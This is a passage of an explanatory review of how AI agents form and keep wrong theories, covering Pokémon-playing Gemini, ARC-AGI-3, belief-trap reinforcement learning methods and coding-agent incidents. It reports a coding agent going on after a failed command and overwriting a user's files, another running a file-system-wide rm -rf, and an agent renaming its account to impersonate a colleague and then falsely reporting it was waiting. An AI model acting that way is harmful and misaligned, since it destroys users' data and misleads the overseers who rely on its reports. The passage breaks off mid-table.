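| Behavior cloning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat the best earlier method by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger. With 466 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is almost 3 points if the results are independent, so either lead could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because both students showed a similar lead. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative, because that method trained on only 293 tasks, while the others could draw on more than 2,300.

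Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student itself reached, much as Spencer and colleagues recommend for cars. With behavior cloning, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is direct evidence that DAgger reduced covariate shift, but it does not show whether the students became less prone to self-conditioning, because Li and colleagues did not vary the number of mistakes in the context. They could test this by giving both students the same half-finished task, once with the early mistakes in its history and once without.

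## Game-playing agents that keep a wrong theory

A language model that plays a game for days produces far more text than its context can hold, so its harness saves goals and summaries and shows them to the model at later steps. A wrong theory about the game can enter these notes and influence where the agent goes and what it sees next. The game keeps responding to the agent's actions, so the agent may still discover its mistake.

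### A search for tea

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, set up a livestream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes how the agent got stuck. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In two later remakes, the guard wants an item called tea instead. Pokémon Blue has no tea, but Gemini mixed up the versions and several times concluded that it needed some. It spent "many, many hours" looking for the tea or trying to give it to the guard.

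Searching is a slow way to learn that something doesn't exist. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that the tea exists, and thinks it equally likely to be in any of 50 places. Even if the agent never overlooks anything, its odds that the tea exists after k empty places are

19 × (50 − k)/50

These odds stay above even until the agent has searched 48 places. Giving the guard a lemonade would settle the question in one try, but an agent that is sure it needs tea has little reason to try it, so this is a case of ungathered evidence. An agent that also forgets which places it has searched will take even longer to correct its mistake.

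### What the harness showed and stored

At each turn, Zhang's harness gave Gemini a screenshot and a text description of part of the game's memory. The text mattered more, because Gemini had trouble reading the screen. When Zhang removed the images during one part of the game, it played about as well without them. The context also contained several kinds of saved information:

| Saved information | Where it came from | When it changed |
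|---|---|---|
| Map of explored squares | The game's memory | Whenever the agent explored a new square |
| Goals | Gemini | Whenever Gemini revised them |
| Summaries of past play | A language model's account of earlier turns | Every 100 turns, with further compression every 1,000 |
| Criticism and advice | A second instance of Gemini | Every 25 turns |

The harness copied the map's contents from the game, so a false belief about the guard could not change the map, but it could enter the other three. Suppose Gemini recalls the tea from a remake and makes finding it a goal. The goal is in the context at the next turn, so Gemini starts searching for it. After 100 turns, a summary of the search replaces the record of individual actions. If Gemini later drops the goal, the summary can lead it to set the same goal again.

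Google calls this "context poisoning", where many parts of the context contain false information about the game. It says the damage can often take "a very long time to undo". Meanwhile, the agent may try strange plans. In one case, it planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping a guard would move. In others, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which cost half its money, to return to a Pokémon Center.

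The second instance of Gemini was supposed to catch such errors, but Google names it as one source of the agent's fixations. It read the same context as the first instance and had the same training. According to *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang's page about the project, the second instance's advice on what to do next came from Gemini's memory of the game and was often wrong or incomplete. Agreement between the two instances was therefore weak evidence that they were right, like the matching gas readings from two robots in the underground search contest. *Research Notes*, an independent account of tests with three models on Pokémon Red, describes a similar critic that sometimes got the player out of a loop but occasionally accepted a false claim from the main conversation.

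Gemini also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google describes this observation as anecdotal. The repetition resembles self-conditioning, although the repeated actions were not necessarily mistakes.

Gemini could get out of a dead end when its failures were obvious. On a road where the game forces the player south, it got stuck on a square blocked on every side except the north, and the harness pressed buttons too slowly for it to escape that way. Walking, an escape rope and digging all failed. After four hours it tried flying to another town, which worked.

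For a second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game's events and item locations. Google reports that the agent avoided several false beliefs from other Pokémon games, but may have lost useful knowledge in a few critical places. It finished in 406.5 hours, compared with 813 in the first run. The improvement can't be attributed to the instruction alone, because Zhang had improved the harness during the first run and the second used a newer version of the model.

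### A lucky win in a game without instructions

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is unreliable, so a cleaner test uses games it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 such games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players see a grid of coloured squares and can press keys or click, but they must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones. At least two people without special training have solved each game. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

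ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two leading models of spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18 percent. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but did not work out how to use it. In one game, Opus learned how to rotate a container and how to dip it in paint, but never combined the two to copy the target pattern.

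Opus won the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions despite having a wrong theory, because the level was forgiving. The game has two target outlines and two characters that the player can switch between, but Opus thought that a click teleported the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus now believed it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

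A win supports a theory only if the win would have been less likely under the alternatives. If Opus had considered teleporting and switching equally likely, and its 37 actions would have won under either rule, the win should have left the odds at one to one. Similarly, in the two-option example, a decoy world gave the same rewards as the real one for every action the learner took. To tell the theories apart, Opus needed an action whose result would differ between them. For example, it could have clicked an empty square, where the character would appear only if the teleporting theory were true.

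### Committing too early or never committing

ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a theory too early, while GPT-5.5 tended not to settle on one. In the game cn04, Opus found by step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was the wrong goal, and by step 60 it was treating changes in the top row of the screen as progress.

GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including correct ones, but didn't turn them into plans. In the game ka59, it recognised the two targets and the second character but didn't act on this. In ar25, it noticed that movements were mirrored, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. An agent like this avoids committing to a wrong theory but cannot benefit from a correct one. It also learns less from its actions, because a failed plan is most informative when it depended on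 a specific theory.

Opus also sometimes abandoned its theories. On the second level of ar25, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then drifted to rules it had made up about punching holes.

Language models did much of this analysis. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. The review doesn't report how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5's explanations came from separate runs in an "analysis mode", because the standard test did not return its reasoning.

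The harness may also explain part of the contrast between the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness discarded OpenAI models' private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the oldest moves eventually disappeared. A model that has to work out the game again at every step could easily keep reconsidering what kind of game it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether the test had denied OpenAI's models features that Anthropic's already had. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

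### What changed by September

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) compares two harnesses running the same model. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra carried forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter also preserved its private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long conversation instead of deleting it.

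| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each row compares the same model at the same reasoning setting, so the difference comes from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat its best Standard result by 34 points. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, even though it preserved more of the model's earlier work.

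The rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43 percent to Astra's 99.9 percent reflects changes in both the model and the harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which suggests that the newer model accounts for much of the improvement, provided that this harness had not changed much since spring. OpenAI found that preserved reasoning and compaction raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, released between GPT-5.5 and Astra, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. That was still below the 48 percent that OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored on those games.

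These scores do not show that wrong theories caused the earlier failures. Preserved reasoning could have helped Astra by saving it from rediscovering the rules. It could also have made wrong theories easier to correct. A short note such as "clicking fills targets" doesn't show that the rule was a guess based on one level, whereas the full reasoning might. But preserved reasoning can also keep mistakes in place, as saved goals did in the Pokémon run. To separate these effects, researchers would have to measure how long each wrong rule lasted with the same model in each harness. They would also have to test preserved reasoning and compaction separately, because both published comparisons combine them.

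The best models have since practically solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, without specifying each model's harness. The failures from spring therefore do not show what leading models can now do in such games. Smaller models can still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 percent in October. Even a perfect score does not show that an agent will abandon a wrong theory in a less orderly setting, because ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and clear endings.

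### Checking a theory against past observations

Successful agents also form wrong theories. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, analysed 119 successful runs by language-model agents with specially designed harnesses on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The agents accepted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules, or about five per run, and later corrected 451 of them (76 percent). In 144 successful runs by people who thought aloud as they played, the researchers found 15 wrong conclusions, and the players corrected 11 of them.

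The difference in totals may be misleading, because the models wrote down many precise claims while people left much of their thinking unspoken. Counting only successful runs also leaves out cases like ka59, where a wrong theory ruined the game. Even in successful runs, the agents left 142 wrong conclusions uncorrected, so winning is weak evidence that an agent has understood the rules.

ARC Prize blamed some failures on comparisons with familiar games. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one game as Breakout. But Liu and colleagues found such comparisons in 26 percent of successful human runs and 22 percent of successful model runs. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. A comparison with a familiar game can therefore be a useful starting point if the player tests it.

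*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that rejected its own theory of a game's goal. The agent thought that filling three cups would win a level, and it predicted that its next plan would fill them all. The plan filled them, but the agent got no reward. It concluded that filling the cups was not the goal, and checked that it had not run out of moves.

Some harnesses make such checks more systematic by having the agent write its theory as a program. The program replays the agent's past actions and predicts the screen after each one. A verifier then compares these predictions with the recorded screens, which takes no extra moves in the game. In ka59, a program for the teleporting theory would predict that the active character leaves its old square after a click. If the recording shows the character still there, the theory is wrong.

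Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of an agent on the 25 public games. The first kept its theory as text, the second had to write it as a program, the third also had to simplify the program, and the fourth also had to check it against past observations. The version with checks scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at both levels of reasoning effort tested, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used far more resources. Each version played each game only once per setting, and the version with checks also came with ready-made templates, so the checks may not explain its whole advantage.

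A stronger model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the text-only version completed every level, using 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. The model came out after the games were public, so this result may not carry over to new games. At lower effort, the version with checks completed every level too.

Replaying past actions helps with misread evidence, but a theory can match every recorded screen and still be wrong about actions the agent has never tried. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports on an earlier agent that also checked its program this way. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games but failed almost completely on some others. The paper suggests that it may have committed early to one wrong theory. It proposes having the agent keep several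 theories and choose actions that could disprove its current one, which would help it gather the missing evidence.

### When inaccurate observations help

An agent can also get stuck repeating the same few actions, even when it sees their results accurately. Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied this in *Probing an Embodied LLM* using a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four two-position joints. The agent has to learn from the results of its moves how some joints block others. It succeeds if it moves a target joint within 20 steps.

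In the physical version, OpenAI's o1 model chose the moves and a robot arm carried them out. When o1 saw ordinary camera images, it misjudged the results of about 22 percent of its moves, compared with 5 percent when it received an exact description of the joints. It solved eight of ten trials either way, within 11 steps with images and within 15 with exact descriptions.

To test whether the errors themselves helped, Zenkri and Brock ran 210 simulated trials with GPT-4o, misreporting the result of each move with a set probability between 0 and 60 percent. With accurate reports, GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3 percent of trials. Its success rate peaked at about 66 percent when 40 percent of reports were wrong, then fell as errors became more frequent.

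Repeated action sequences followed the opposite pattern. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions occurred more than once in a trial. Loops appeared in about 80 percent of trials with accurate reports and were about 26 percent less common at the 40 percent noise level. Across the experiment, the correlation between loops and success was −0.69. Accurate reports may lead to more loops because, when a joint is blocked, they show the agent the same state as before and give it no new reason to try something else. A false report changes what the agent sees, which may lead it to try a different action.

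Because the researchers set the noise level themselves, the simulation is good evidence that noise raised GPT-4o's success rate, but much weaker evidence that it did so by reducing loops. Successful trials end early, which leaves less time for a sequence to repeat. An agent choosing among the four joints at random would repeat some sequence of three in roughly three quarters of 20-step trials, but in only about 8 percent of eight-step trials. Noise that raised success for any other reason would therefore also reduce the number of loops. Comparing only the first eight steps of trials that lasted at least that long would remove much of this effect.

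The result may not apply to newer models or other puzzles, because Zenkri and Brock tested only two older OpenAI models on one puzzle layout. They also used different models for the physical and simulated trials. A simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles received exact descriptions of the joints and succeeded in every trial, so accurate observations are not harmful in themselves.

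## Agents trained to ask questions

An agent in the lockbox puzzle learns by moving joints, but in other tasks it has to learn by asking someone. MediQ, for example, gives a model a short description of a patient, a medical question and four possible answers. Before choosing an answer, the model questions the patient, who is played by another language model. The evidence it gets depends on what it asks, so if it never asks about medicines, it may not learn which ones the patient takes.

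Such tasks require an agent to choose useful questions and update correctly on the replies. A number game shows how each can fail. Suppose an agent has to find a number made of three different digits from 1 to 4, which gives 24 possibilities. It guesses 123 and learns that all three digits are correct but in the wrong places. Only 231 and 312 fit. If the agent now guesses 132, the reply will be the same for both numbers (one digit in place, two misplaced), so it learns nothing. The guess also shows poor updating, because the first reply had already ruled out a 1 in first place.

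### Belief traps

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, analyse how an agent's questioning can stall. They measure the agent's distance from the truth as −log b, where b is the probability it assigns to the true answer. This distance is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, 2.3 when b is 10 percent and 4.6 when b is 1 percent.

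Their main assumption is that updating errors grow with this distance. When the model is far from the truth, they assume that its update after a reply leaves it worse off than Bayes' rule would after the same reply, by at least m times the distance minus a constant.

Suppose each question halves the possibilities, so perfect updating would double b and shorten the distance by 0.69. Suppose the model's errors also add back 20 percent of the current distance. If b is 10 percent, the distance falls by 0.69 − 0.46 = 0.23. If b is 1 percent, it rises by 0.92 − 0.69 = 0.23, even though the question is just as good. Each round multiplies the distance by 1.2 and subtracts 0.69, so the loop gain is 1.2. The agent makes progress if b starts above 1/32, or about 3 percent, and gets further from the truth if b starts below that.

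The general theorem follows the same logic. A reply carries limited information, while errors grow with distance, so beyond some distance the expected progress is zero or negative. Zou and colleagues call this region a belief trap. The result concerns averages, so an unusually helpful reply could still get an agent out.

The theorem does not show where real agents get stuck. For yes/no questions, it guarantees a trap only beyond a distance of 4/m. With m = 0.2, as in the example, the guarantee applies only if b is below one in 400 million. The proof also assumes that every reply is possible whatever the answer is, but in the number game a reply can rule a number out completely.

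Zou and colleagues checked the assumption on one task, in which a model estimates a user's taste in films. They collected more than 150,000 updates from Qwen2.5 models and used the squared distance between the model's estimate and the user's true preferences in place of −log b. Errors tended to grow with distance. But the fitted slope was 0.10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.47 for the 32-billion-parameter model. This doesn't fit their suggestion that smaller models get trapped sooner because their errors grow faster, although the two lines cover different ranges of distance.

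### When training punishes a good question

In these tasks, reinforcement learning usually rewards only a correct answer at the end of a run. The training algorithm then has to estimate how much each question contributed to the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem in language models, calls it the core bottleneck.

PPO, a common algorithm, estimates at each step how well the run is likely to end, and gives the step credit if things turn out better than estimated. Suppose the estimate equals the probability the agent assigns to the true answer. A good question raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, but then the agent gets stuck and asks eight useless questions, which each lower it by 0.05 on average, to 0.1. If all later steps count equally, the expected credit for the good question is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so training makes that question less likely. The credit would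 have been +0.1 with only four useless questions, and +0.3 if the run had ended right after the good question.

The paper proves in its second theorem that a long enough useless tail can reverse the credit in this way. The theorem requires the belief in the truth to keep falling, which is a stronger condition than a stall. If the belief stayed at 0.5 in the example, the good question would keep its credit of 0.3.

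Zou and colleagues found that, as predicted, early steps in failed runs received less credit than when the researchers cut off the tails. The effect was stronger when runs could last longer. However, the theorem doesn't cover GRPO, another algorithm they used, which gives every token in a run the same credit.

### Cutting off stalled runs

Their remedy, T3 (Truncating Belief-Trapped Trajectories), ends a training run once progress stalls. Nobody can observe the trap directly, so each task has its own warning sign:

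| Task | What the agent has to find | When T3 ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | A hidden number | A guess contradicts earlier replies |
| Circuits | Hidden logic circuits among a list of candidates | Three turns rule out no candidate |
| Story puzzles | The explanation of a strange situation | Five replies in a row are "unknown" |
| Preferences | How much a user values each feature of a film | The estimate gets worse twice in a row |
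| Film recommendation | The unseen film the user would like best | The estimate gets worse twice in a row |

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with three algorithms. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without and with T3:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Circuits | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Preferences | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
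| Film recommendation | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

On the story puzzles, T3 improved the match with the correct explanation by up to 8 points. The paper's abstract mentions gains of up to 30 points, which fits the number guessing results, but film recommendation improved by as much as 41. Part of the film gain came from avoiding the harm done by ordinary training, which with all three algorithms lowered the score below the untrained model's 27.7 percent. The smallest gains could be chance, because with 300 test problems, the difference between two scores near 50 percent has a standard error of about 4 points.

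Shorter runs also save computing. On the circuits task, PPO with T3 reached a reward of 0.65 with 34 percent fewer tokens.

T3 can end a run that is still useful. In the number game, suppose the digits go from 1 to 5 and the reply to 123 is that two digits are in place and the third is not in the number. Six numbers fit: 124, 125, 143, 153, 423 and 523. The guess 421 is not one of them, but it would get a different reply for each of the six, so the agent would be certain to get the number on its next guess. Guessing one of the six first would take slightly longer on average, 2.17 guesses instead of 2. T3 would still end the run at 421, because that guess contradicts an earlier reply.

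Zou and colleagues measured this risk on the circuits task by ending runs at random. With a 10 percent chance of stopping at each step, the model solved 69.0 percent of problems, compared with 61.7 percent under ordinary PPO. Almost half of T3's gain on this task might therefore come from shorter runs, whether or not the agent was stuck. With a 50 percent chance, the model solved only 13.2 percent. In another test, they cut off some successful runs at the third turn. The more runs they cut off, the less credit the early questions received.

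Unlike training on planted errors, T3 also gives the agent little practice at recovering.

### Two weak skills that hide each other

Much of the same team traced the problem to the two skills themselves in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They found that a model's reward could rise during training while its questions became no more informative, which they call information self-locking.

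Suppose a model asks a patient about medicines but ignores a revealing reply. The question then makes no difference to the diagnosis, so training does not favour asking it. Updating too little on replies therefore makes it harder for the model to learn which questions are good. If the model asks poor questions, it gets few useful replies and has little chance to learn how to update on them.

To test the first half of this explanation, Zou and colleagues kept the questions and replies fixed but replaced the model's updating with a hand-written rule or a stronger model. The correlation between informative questions and success became much higher, so the model's own updating had been weakening it.

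For the second half, they replaced every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown" and measured how much accuracy fell. They also measured how consistently the model stayed with its first judgment:

| | Accuracy with real replies | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Adherence to first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 78.7 |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 92.8 |

Losing the patient's replies lowered the model's accuracy by 10.75 points before training but only 5.5 afterwards. Training raised accuracy by about 20 points with real replies and by 25 without them, so the model seems to have learned mostly to answer from the initial description.

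The higher adherence could reflect stubbornness, as Zou and colleagues interpret it, or better first judgments, since a model that is right more often at first should also change its mind less often. Telling the two apart would require counting how often the model keeps a wrong first judgment after a reply contradicts it.

The paper also proves that when both skills are weak, training improves them slowly. Each step improves the choice of questions by at most a fixed fraction of the current skill at updating, and improves updating by at most a fixed fraction of the two skills combined. If both fractions are 1 percent, the larger skill grows by at most 2 percent per step, so it needs at least 117 steps to grow tenfold. The paper's PPO runs lasted 200 steps. The theorem describes a delay, but training may end before the model gets past it.

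### Moving credit within a run

AReW, short for Advantage Reweighting, labels individual steps as good or bad. In MediQ, a question is bad if it repeats an earlier one or the patient replies "Unknown", and good otherwise. An update to the model's stated belief can be labelled good if it moves the belief towards the true answer, which the developers know during training.

The method then moves credit from bad steps to good ones within the same run. Suppose a failed run has two good questions and four bad ones, all with a credit of −0.1. AReW might add 0.2 to each good question and subtract 0.1 from each bad one, which leaves the good ones at +0.1 and the bad ones at −0.2. The changes sum to zero, and the reward for the final answer stays the same.

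The table shows scores out of 100 for two models trained with PPO, before and after adding AReW for both skills:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 features per question | 24.0 → 49.3 | 27.3 → 54.7 |
| Preferences, 3 features per question | 18.3 → 80.3 | 11.0 → 77.7 |
| Preferences, all 8 features at once | 30.5 → 47.9 | 55.2 → 61.3 |
| Preferences, all 6 features at once | 32.0 → 44.5 | 6.0 → 54.7 |
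| MediQ | 50.5 → 61.3 | 63.5 → 70.8 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 → 41.0 | 24.3 → 44.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 → 42.3 | 31.0 → 49.0 |

The other two tasks come from τ²-bench, which simulates a telephone company's customer service. In one, the agent solves the problem alone, and AReW raised its reward and reduced its tool errors. In the other, the agent can use its own tools or ask the customer to carry out repairs. When trained with ordinary PPO, it increasingly left the work to the customer. This solved some problems, but the agent used its own tools less and so had fewer chances to learn the repairs that only it could make. AReW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 with a 14-billion-parameter model.

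Some of these gains are uncertain because results seem to vary a lot between runs. On the preference task with three features per question, Zou and colleagues reversed some labels at random. Qwen's score fell from 80.3 to 40.0 when 10 percent of the labels were reversed, but was 65.0 when 20 percent were. More reversed labels should not help, so chance probably explains much of that difference. Ordinary training on MediQ also gave a score of 50.5 in the main results but 61.00 in the "Unknown" test.

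The labels matter more than how AReW uses them. On the same preference task, adding the labels to the reward raised the score from 18.3 to 73.7, close to AReW's 80.3. AReW's advantage was larger when 20 percent of the labels were wrong, scoring 65.0 compared with 32.3 for adding the labels to the reward.

### Larger models and less tidy tasks

The models trained with T3 or AReW had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tasks had a short list of possible answers or replies that followed fixed rules. T3 helped a 3-billion-parameter model only a little. Some larger models do well on certain tasks without either method. OpenAI's older o3-mini solved 92.7 percent of the circuits problems and 83.3 percent of the film recommendations, more than any model trained with T3. But it reached only 44.7 percent on the preference task, so general reasoning ability was not enough for every task that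 required asking questions.

Independent work suggests that larger agents also stall. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which an agent writes down what it believes, what it still needs to know and what it still has to do. The harness flags the agent as trapped if these gaps remain open for several steps without progress. In RCA-100, a test of diagnosing software failures, it flagged 74 percent of runs by Kimi-K3 and 53 percent by GLM-5.3. Models with stronger overall results generally had fewer flagged runs. In 78 percent of the traps detected in a clinical diagnosis test, the agent's picture of the situation had stopped changing.

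Stalling does not always make an agent fail. Kimi-K3 stalled more often than GLM-5.3 on RCA-100 but was slightly more accurate (51.5 percent against 49.5). Luo and colleagues also try to help a stalled agent recover during the task, which T3 does not do. If the agent lacks information, the harness prompts it to look for evidence that separates the remaining explanations, and if the agent is repeating itself, the harness blocks the repeated step. Removing trap detection and recovery lowered accuracy on RCA-100 by 5 to 7 points, or five to seven of the 103 cases. The full harness used about five times as many tokens as an agent that simply kept its history.

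These results show that stalls happen in larger models, but they don't show that updating errors grow with distance from the truth. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, provide some evidence that stalls are not inevitable. They gave small Qwen3 models transcripts of the game Twenty Questions, with questions asked by DeepSeek-V3.2, and measured the probability each model assigned to the secret word. On average, this probability rose steadily, and it rose faster in games that ended in success. Individual games could still have stalled despite the rising average, and because another model chose the questions, the experiment tested only updating.

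Auzina and colleagues then rewarded each question by how much it increased the log of this probability, which is the same as shortening the distance −log b. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with only a reward for the outcome raised its success rate from 13.3 to 24.4 percent, and adding the reward for each question raised it to 33.7 percent. This supports the idea that questions need their own credit, although the outcome reward alone also helped. The benefit carried over to murder mysteries and customer service, but the method also needs the true answer during training.

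Medical tests of larger models show similar problems with both skills. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini received facts about a patient one piece at a time. When the diagnostic question came first, they often answered too early and lost accuracy. Putting the question last largely removed the loss, which suggests that the models could use the evidence if they waited for it. But waiting does not help an agent that has to collect the evidence itself. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), doctors asked a simulated patient questions that distinguished between likely diagnoses, while models relied on generic screening questions and were easily misled by vague answers.

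Models also commit to an answer when no correct one is available. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions. Five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55 to 81 percent of the time, and safety instructions only partly helped. None of these three medical studies trained models, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour.

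An agent can also ask good questions and update its beliefs correctly but still act badly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the open model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where it could see everything. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, an error that better questions or better updating would not have prevented.

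## Coding agents that act on an unchecked assumption

The model in the grid world could try again after walking into a wall, but a coding agent (a language model whose harness lets it run commands and edit files) often works on files that have no other copy. If it is wrong about what is on the disk, its next command may destroy those files, and correcting the belief afterwards will not restore them.

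### The folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. According to Slashdot, he asked it to move the files from his earlier coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". His account and a report in the AI Incident Database suggest this sequence:

1. Gemini could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
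2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, but Gemini carried on as if it had worked.
3. It moved the first file. If a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. This would have renamed the first file without losing anything.
4. It moved the second file to the same destination, which replaced the first.
5. Each later move replaced the file before it.

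The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* says that the moves overwrote all but one file and that attempts to reverse them failed.

Listing the folder's contents between steps 2 and 3 would have stopped the sequence before any damage. Even after the first move, checking the disk would have shown a file where the folder should be. Each later move destroyed one file. With 20 files, a check after the tenth move would have saved 11.

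A completed move looks much the same whether it puts a file into a folder or renames it, so the moves gave Gemini little reason to check the destination. Gemini may also have been unable to check. *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, a discussion Gupta started as anuraag2601, quotes Gemini's apology, which mentions security constraints that stopped it from searching outside the project folder. If the destination was outside that folder, Gemini could move files there without being able to inspect the location.

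In its apology, Gemini wrote only that the first command "likely failed silently", so it was guessing at the cause after the loss. Gupta gave the fuller explanation and also posted what an editor's note in the AI Incident Database calls a purported transcript of the session.

### A deletion that left nothing to check

A 2026 case shows a mistake that looking at the disk afterwards could not have fixed. The CyberSec Guru, a security site, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was clearing an application's cache for a project that makes 3D records of historical inscriptions in Bengaluru. The agent wrote a command to find each cache folder and run

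`rm -rf "$1"/*`

where `$1` stood for the folder's path. This deletes everything inside the folder. But the agent had put these instructions in double quotes, so the computer filled in `$1` too early, before it had a value. With the path missing, only `/*` remained, which means everything from the top of the file system down. The command then tried to delete every file that the account running it had permission to delete.

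This mistake did its damage in a single command, while Gemini's took several. The agent could have caught it by first printing the files the command would delete, because the list would have started with the system's main folders instead of cache files. The command also discarded error messages, so nobody would have seen the warnings about system files it wasn't allowed to delete.

### Where longer tasks fail

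*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents' success changes as tasks get longer. The researchers lengthened more than 700 tasks from four areas (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected over 3,100 runs from variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

Success rates stayed fairly steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came early for web and robot tasks and later for operating system and database tasks. After the drop, nearly all runs failed, so the gap between models narrowed in every area except robotics.

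Wang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to small error rates that compound from step to step. But if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the largest drop would come first. For example, if each part of a task succeeds 90 percent of the time, overall success is 90, 81, 73 and 66 percent for one to four parts. The decline is instead gradual at first and then sharp, which suggests that the later parts are harder, or that earlier parts make them harder.

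A language model sorted the failures into seven types. In one type, called history error accumulation, a command fails silently, the agent treats it as done, and later commands depend on it. This closely matches the Gemini incident. Planning errors and forgotten instructions were also common. The model's labels agreed well with a person's on 40 failed runs, but two people agreed with each other less well, so the exact share of each type is uncertain.

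### Evidence that agents had but did not use

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems working mostly on research questions. They asked where each error entered, whether anything later contradicted it, and what could have stopped it.

In one example from a simulated software company, an agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is stored. It renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else, and then reports for 81 turns that it is waiting for a reply.

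In the 88 runs where they could measure it, the error typically entered 18 percent of the way through. The most common causes were wrong decisions despite adequate information (42 percent of all runs) and made-up facts or results (26 percent). In 68 runs, or 72 percent, something contradicted the error before the run failed:

| What happened to the contradicting evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
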